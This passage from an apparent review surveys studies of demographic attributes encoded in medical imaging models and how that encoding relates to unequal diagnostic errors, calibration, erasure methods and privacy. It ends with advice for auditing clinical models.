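Both studies removed only linear information. After residualization, a small neural network still decoded sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Residualization may itself create some of this signal, because it subtracts a different amount for each group. If an embedding value is exactly 0 for many patients and the group averages are 4 and 2, those zeros become −4 in one group and −2 in the other, which reveals the group.

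LEACE avoids this problem because it calculates the change from the activation alone, but it too left nonlinear traces. In Askari and Golnari's study, a small neural network decoded sex from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model, with an AUROC of 0.998 before erasure and 0.994 afterwards. For race, the AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.666. Sharma found that after LEACE, linear probes did no better than guessing whether patients in ODIR-5K were 60 or older, but a network did about as well as before (0.721 against 0.722, with RETFound). *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (Santos, Marzullo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that demographic information is spread across the whole embedding and survives the removal of individual features.

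Both studies used linear disease classifiers in their main tests. These could not have used the remaining traces, but a more flexible classifier might. When Sharma replaced the linear cardiomegaly classifier with a small neural network, erasing sex and age lowered its performance by only 0.005 to 0.015. The network may have recovered part of what the erasure hid from linear classifiers. Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear form of erasure on five attributes. Erasing heart failure and age still had the largest effects. Erasing sex and race had the smallest, each about a fifth as large as the effect of erasing heart failure.

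Hospitals often use models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task, and results from frozen models may not apply to them. Kim and colleagues leave this question open. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks. On PAPILA, the AUROC for glaucoma barely changed, but the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, which had more data and less confounding by age, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15.

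## Encoded attributes and unequal errors between patient groups

A disease model can make more errors for one group of patients than for another, even if its predictions barely depend on group membership. For example, when Kim and colleagues removed race from their embeddings, the difference in AUROC between racial groups hardly changed. To judge whether encoding explains such a gap, we first need to know which errors the gap measures.

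### Measuring a gap

The false negative rate is the share of sick patients whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags:

FNR = FN / (FN + TP)  and  FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

TP is the number of sick patients the model detects, FN the number of sick patients it misses, FP the number of healthy patients it flags as sick, and TN the number of healthy patients it clears. The gap is the rate in one group minus the rate in a reference group. Many chest X-ray models also have an output for "no finding", where a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. Researchers call the false positive rate for this output the underdiagnosis rate.

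A model is calibrated for a group of patients if each score matches the proportion of the group's patients with that score who have the disease. For example, 60% of those with a score of 0.6 are sick.

Suppose an X-ray can show a strong sign of a disease, a weak sign or none. In both groups, 60% of sick patients have the strong sign, 30% the weak one and 10% neither. Among healthy patients, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. The disease is more common in group 1, which has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, than in group 2, which has 100 sick and 400 healthy. A model that recognizes the group can give every patient the correct risk:

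| Sign | Group 1: sick, healthy | Score | Group 2: sick, healthy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60, 10 | 0.86 | 60, 40 | 0.60 |
| Weak | 30, 30 | 0.50 | 30, 120 | 0.20 |
| None | 10, 60 | 0.14 | 10, 240 | 0.04 |

The model is calibrated for both groups, and its AUROC is 0.825 in each. But with a threshold of 0.4 for everyone, it flags patients with weak signs only in group 1. It therefore misses 10% of sick patients in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and its false positive rates are 40% and 10%, respectively.

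If the model could not distinguish the groups, it would have to give each sign the same score in both (0.71, 0.29 or 0.06). With the threshold unchanged, it would flag only patients with a strong sign and miss 40% of sick patients in each group. The gap would disappear only because the model would miss more sick patients in group 1, which researchers call "levelling down". Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would reduce the false negative rate to 10% in both groups, but the model would then flag 40% of healthy patients in each. At either threshold, the scores would no longer be calibrated by group, because a strong sign would score 0.71 although the true risk is 0.86 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2.

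### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

The best evidence that encoding an attribute can contribute to unequal errors between patient groups comes from experiments that vary how strongly a network encodes it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays and fitted a linear probe for age to its second-to-last layer. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age.

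Brown and colleagues then trained the disease model together with an output for age and, unlike Alain and Bengio, let the probe's gradient reach the model. They multiplied the age gradient by a chosen factor before it reached the shared layers. A positive factor made the layers encode age more strongly, while a negative one reversed the gradient and made them encode it less. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random starts each, then froze each model and fitted a new age probe to check how much the encoding had changed.

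To measure unfairness, they fitted two logistic regressions that predict from age whether the model flags a patient, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones. The "separation", s, is the average absolute value of the two age coefficients. If s is zero, neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. Over ten years of age, the odds of being flagged change by a factor of about e¹⁰ˢ, or about 22% when s is 0.02.

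Patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. Brown and colleagues also made a biased training set, in which they widened this difference to 11.2 years by leaving out some patients, and a balanced one, in which the ages roughly matched:

| Training set | Correlation between age-probe error and separation |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) |

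A negative correlation means that models with less age information had smaller gaps. With the biased training set, reversing the gradient roughly halved the separation and reduced disease detection only slightly. With the original training set, gradient reversal improved fairness a little but lowered overall performance.

The same experiment shows that a probe's score cannot predict the size of a gap. Among models whose age probes had an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 after balanced training (a disparity of 1.6% per decade of age) and 0.0384 after biased training (47% per decade), although the layers encoded about the same amount of age information.

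Brown and colleagues found a similar link for race in models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. The gap tended to be larger when a probe could decode race more accurately (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the fairer models detected the condition as well as the original model did.

Brown and colleagues found no clear link between age encoding and unequal errors in a model for skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. But the correlation between age-probe error and separation was only −0.18, with a p-value of 0.07, and they concluded that a shortcut through age was probably not the main cause of the gap. However, −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the two cases differ less than one would conclude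 from the significance tests. They also acknowledge that their method detects a shortcut without measuring how much of the gap it causes.

### Encoding and gaps in thousands of models

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease label, the sensitive attribute, the training method and its settings. They fitted a linear probe to each model's second-to-last layer to measure how it encoded the attribute. They also measured gaps between patient groups in underdiagnosis for "no finding" and in false negative rates for the other labels. These gaps reached 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults.

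Among the chest X-ray models, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in errors between patient groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.81 for an enlarged heart and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and sex. Yang and colleagues also found encoded attributes and unequal errors in models for skin and retinal images.

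Yang and colleagues interpret the correlations as a sign that models use demographic shortcuts. However, the models also differed in settings such as the learning rate, and a setting that lets a network fit its training data more closely could increase both the encoding and the gap. Brown and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation because they changed the encoding directly.

Yang and colleagues tested methods for reducing the gaps. One method, DANN, trains a second network to predict the attribute from the activations, and trains the disease model to make that prediction fail. For an enlarged heart, the false negative rates of ordinary models differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. DANN and a method that focuses training on the group for which the model performs worst could close this gap with a similar AUROC. For "no finding", however,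 models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The example with three signs shows how this can happen. With a threshold of 0.4, the calibrated scores give unequal error rates. Giving each sign the same score for everyone equalizes the rates, but the scores are then no longer calibrated in each group.

A model's fairness at one hospital poorly predicted its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections of chest X-rays. Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also had a high AUROC on the new images. But in five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR had larger gaps on the new images, and in three more the gaps were only weakly related. A model trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap in underdiagnosis on that dataset, but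 a gap of 3.2 points on MIMIC-CXR. Its underdiagnosis rate was higher on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Probes were useful for choosing a model to use at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model. Across 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on new images than choosing the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. DANN also had the smallest average gaps of the six training methods. These results are the strongest practical arguments for measuring encoding, but they are weaker for race than for age and sex because only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include patients' race, so all tests of race on new images relied on one dataset.

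### An audit of a foundation model

Training a model on more data does not necessarily narrow the gaps in error between patient groups. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) audited a proprietary model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside researchers could submit images and receive embeddings, but could not change the model. Glocker and colleagues trained three disease classifiers on these embeddings, one linear and two with several hidden layers, and compared them with the DenseNet-121 they had earlier probed for race.

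In their audit, Glocker and colleagues looked for encoded attributes without a probe, by comparing how men and women, and pairs of racial groups, were distributed along the main directions of variation in the embeddings. On the three directions most related to disease, 10 of 12 comparisons showed significant differences in the foundation model and 4 of 12 in the DenseNet.

They then measured disease detection on test sets resampled to balance race, age and disease frequency. For each classifier, they set one threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20% and calculated J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, for every group. For the classifiers built on the foundation model, J for effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in Black patients than the average across groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women. The DenseNet had smaller gaps between groups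 and did better overall.

Glocker and colleagues concluded that the foundation model's biases led to these disparities and that it may be unsafe for clinical use. The disparities justify caution, but comparing two models cannot show that encoding caused them. The DenseNet had learned from CheXpert images, whereas more than 700,000 of the foundation model's training images came from India. The researchers could also adapt all of the DenseNet's layers to the task, but with the foundation model they could adapt only the classifier on top.

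### Gaps that start in the data

Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can treat groups unequally if the data do. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe three sources of such bias:

- **Prevalence:** a disease is more common in one group's data. In their example, unequal access to dermatology clinics changes how often skin disease appears among the recorded patients of each racial group.
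- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different in different groups. This can happen if one region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage, or if hospitals use different equipment.
- **Annotation:** the labels follow different standards. Software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports might make more errors in Spanish than in English.

Each of these also has a legitimate counterpart. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and this will still be true where doctors use the model, so a model that ignored age would discard valid evidence. Jones and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell such a case from an unfair one with the same causal structure using the data alone. A probe doesn't help, since it would find the attribute in both. Someone has to decide, from medical and ethical knowledge, whether the association should affect the diagnosis.

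Encoding can nevertheless determine who is harmed by errors in the labels. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this by splitting a prediction into its parts:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) p(a | x)

The probability of disease y given image x is the average of the disease's probabilities in each group a, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group given the image.

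Suppose that in two equally large patient groups, 60% of patients with a certain shadow have a disease, but a quarter of the sick patients in group 1 are mislabeled as healthy. In the training data, 45% of patients with the shadow in group 1 are then labeled as sick, compared with 60% in group 2. If the image reveals the group, the model learns both rates, and with a threshold of 0.5 it misses every sick patient with the shadow in group 1. If the image does not reveal the group, the model learns the average, 52.5%, and flags every patient with the shadow, so the label errors lead to a gap only when the model can tell the groups apart.

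Jones and Glocker tested this by mislabelling 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They first trained networks to predict each attribute from the images. The AUROC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. When the AUROC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the easier the mislabelled group was to identify, the more accuracy it lost, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

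This supports the explanation, but all six combinations above 0.9 used chest X-rays and all five below it used skin or retinal images. Other differences between the datasets, such as their size, could therefore explain some of the contrast.

### Removing the attribute

Removing a group attribute from a model's representation is meant to stop the model from treating the group differently, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal error rates. It is unnecessary because a model can encode an attribute without using it. A small example shows why it is insufficient.

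Suppose two groups have 100 patients each, half of them sick, and the representation is a single number, 0 or 1. It is 1 for 50 patients in each group, so no probe of any kind can identify a patient's group. But 45 of those 50 patients are sick in group 1 and only 30 in group 2, perhaps because the disease looks different in group 2. A model that flags every patient with a 1 misses 10% of sick patients in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

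Removing the attribute can also discard useful information. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, call a removal "effective" if it takes out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded, and "harmless" if it keeps everything that helps to predict the label. They proved that it cannot be both when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. The argument has three steps:

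1. Ordinary training encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the training labels.
2. If there is something to remove, the attribute must therefore help in training, and so also in a test on similar data.
3. Removing it then loses information about the test labels.

The first step is an assumption that real networks often violate. Probes could decode race even from a network with random weights, and tense from language models that did not need it for their task. Removing such incidental information might not reduce performance. The rest of the argument does not depend on the assumption. When an attribute adds information beyond the signs of disease, a representation without it must be less informative. In the example with three signs, a weak sign means a risk of 0.50 in one group and 0.20 in the other, and a model blind to group cannot tell these patients apart.

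Jones and colleagues also trained models with an adversarial method similar to DANN on the same 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. On test data like the training data, these models were no more accurate for either group than ordinarily trained ones, and sometimes less. They then added biases to the training data and tested on unaltered data. The method helped the disadvantaged group only if the bias had changed how the images looked and the attribute was easy to read from them. When the attribute was hard to read, removing it made the models substantially less accurate for both groups, possibly because the same features also carried signs of the disease.

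This can be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that DANN had the smallest gaps on new images, because Yang and colleagues measured differences between groups, while Jones and colleagues measured the model's accuracy for each group. A method can reduce a gap without improving the results of either group, as levelling down does. The studies also tested different kinds of change. Moving to another hospital alters many things at once, whereas the artificial biases altered one.

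### Fairness and privacy

Encoded attributes also raise a privacy concern. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to try to find out whether a particular patient was in its training data. If encoding these attributes made patients both easier to identify and easier to treat unequally, erasing the attributes might solve both problems. Askari and Golnari tested this in their LEACE experiment on CheXpert by erasing sex, race and age together from frozen embeddings.

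They measured underdiagnosis relative to the largest age group, patients aged 60 to 80, using the same thresholds for everyone. With embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a general medical image model, and a small neural network as the classifier, the gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap changed from −2.7 to +3.5 points, so the classifier missed disease in them more often than in the reference group. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, that gap hardly changed.

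A likely explanation for the age result is that younger patients are more often healthy, so a classifier that can read age gives them lower risks, as with the rarer-disease group in the earlier example. If so, erasure may have worsened calibration within age groups, which Askari and Golnari did not measure. A smaller gap could also mean that the classifier missed more patients in the reference group rather than fewer young patients.

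The privacy test used 200 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the same patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. It measured how well an attacker could tell from a classifier's scores whether it had been trained on a patient's images. Erasure did not weaken the attack, whose AUROC went from 0.698 to 0.700 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 with RAD-DINO.

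Nonlinear probes could still decode sex after the erasure, so this result alone does not rule out that demographic information helps an attacker. But Askari and Golnari also checked whether the attack worked better on patients whose sex, race or age a linear probe identified more confidently. In 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation never exceeded 0.035 in either direction.

How the researchers trained the classifier mattered much more. With RAD-DINO embeddings, training a small neural network for 30 passes through the data instead of five raised the attack's AUROC from 0.694 to 0.907, while the network's AUROC for disease stayed at 0.770. Fairness and privacy therefore need separate tests, at least for classifiers trained on frozen embeddings.

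### Probes in an audit

An audit of a clinical model should measure the model's errors before probing its layers. For each group, the auditor needs the false negative and false positive rates at the threshold the hospital will use, as well as AUROC and calibration. The error rates need margins of error because they are imprecise in small groups. If a model misses 20 of 100 sick patients in a group, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such groups is about 11 points.

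If there is a gap, the next step is to look for causes outside the model. Resampling the test set, as Glocker and colleagues did with their disease model, shows how much of the gap comes from differences in age or disease frequency. Checking a sample of labels in every group is equally important, because a model that reproduces errors in its training labels will appear accurate if the test labels contain the same errors.

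A probe can show which attributes the model could be using. If an attribute is easy to decode, the labels deserve a closer check, because the model may have learned a group's labelling errors separately. When several models detect disease about equally well, Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer the one that encodes the attribute least, but they do not justify skipping tests at the new hospital. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not then require such external validation.

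To find out whether the encoded attribute contributes to the gap, the auditor has to change the encoding, by erasure or by Brown and colleagues' method, and measure the errors again. Rerunning the probe shows whether the change worked. If the probe's score falls and the gap stays the same, the gap probably has another cause, although nonlinear information may remain. If the gap shrinks, the auditor still has to compare each group's error rates and calibration before and after, because the model may only have become worse for the group it used to serve better.
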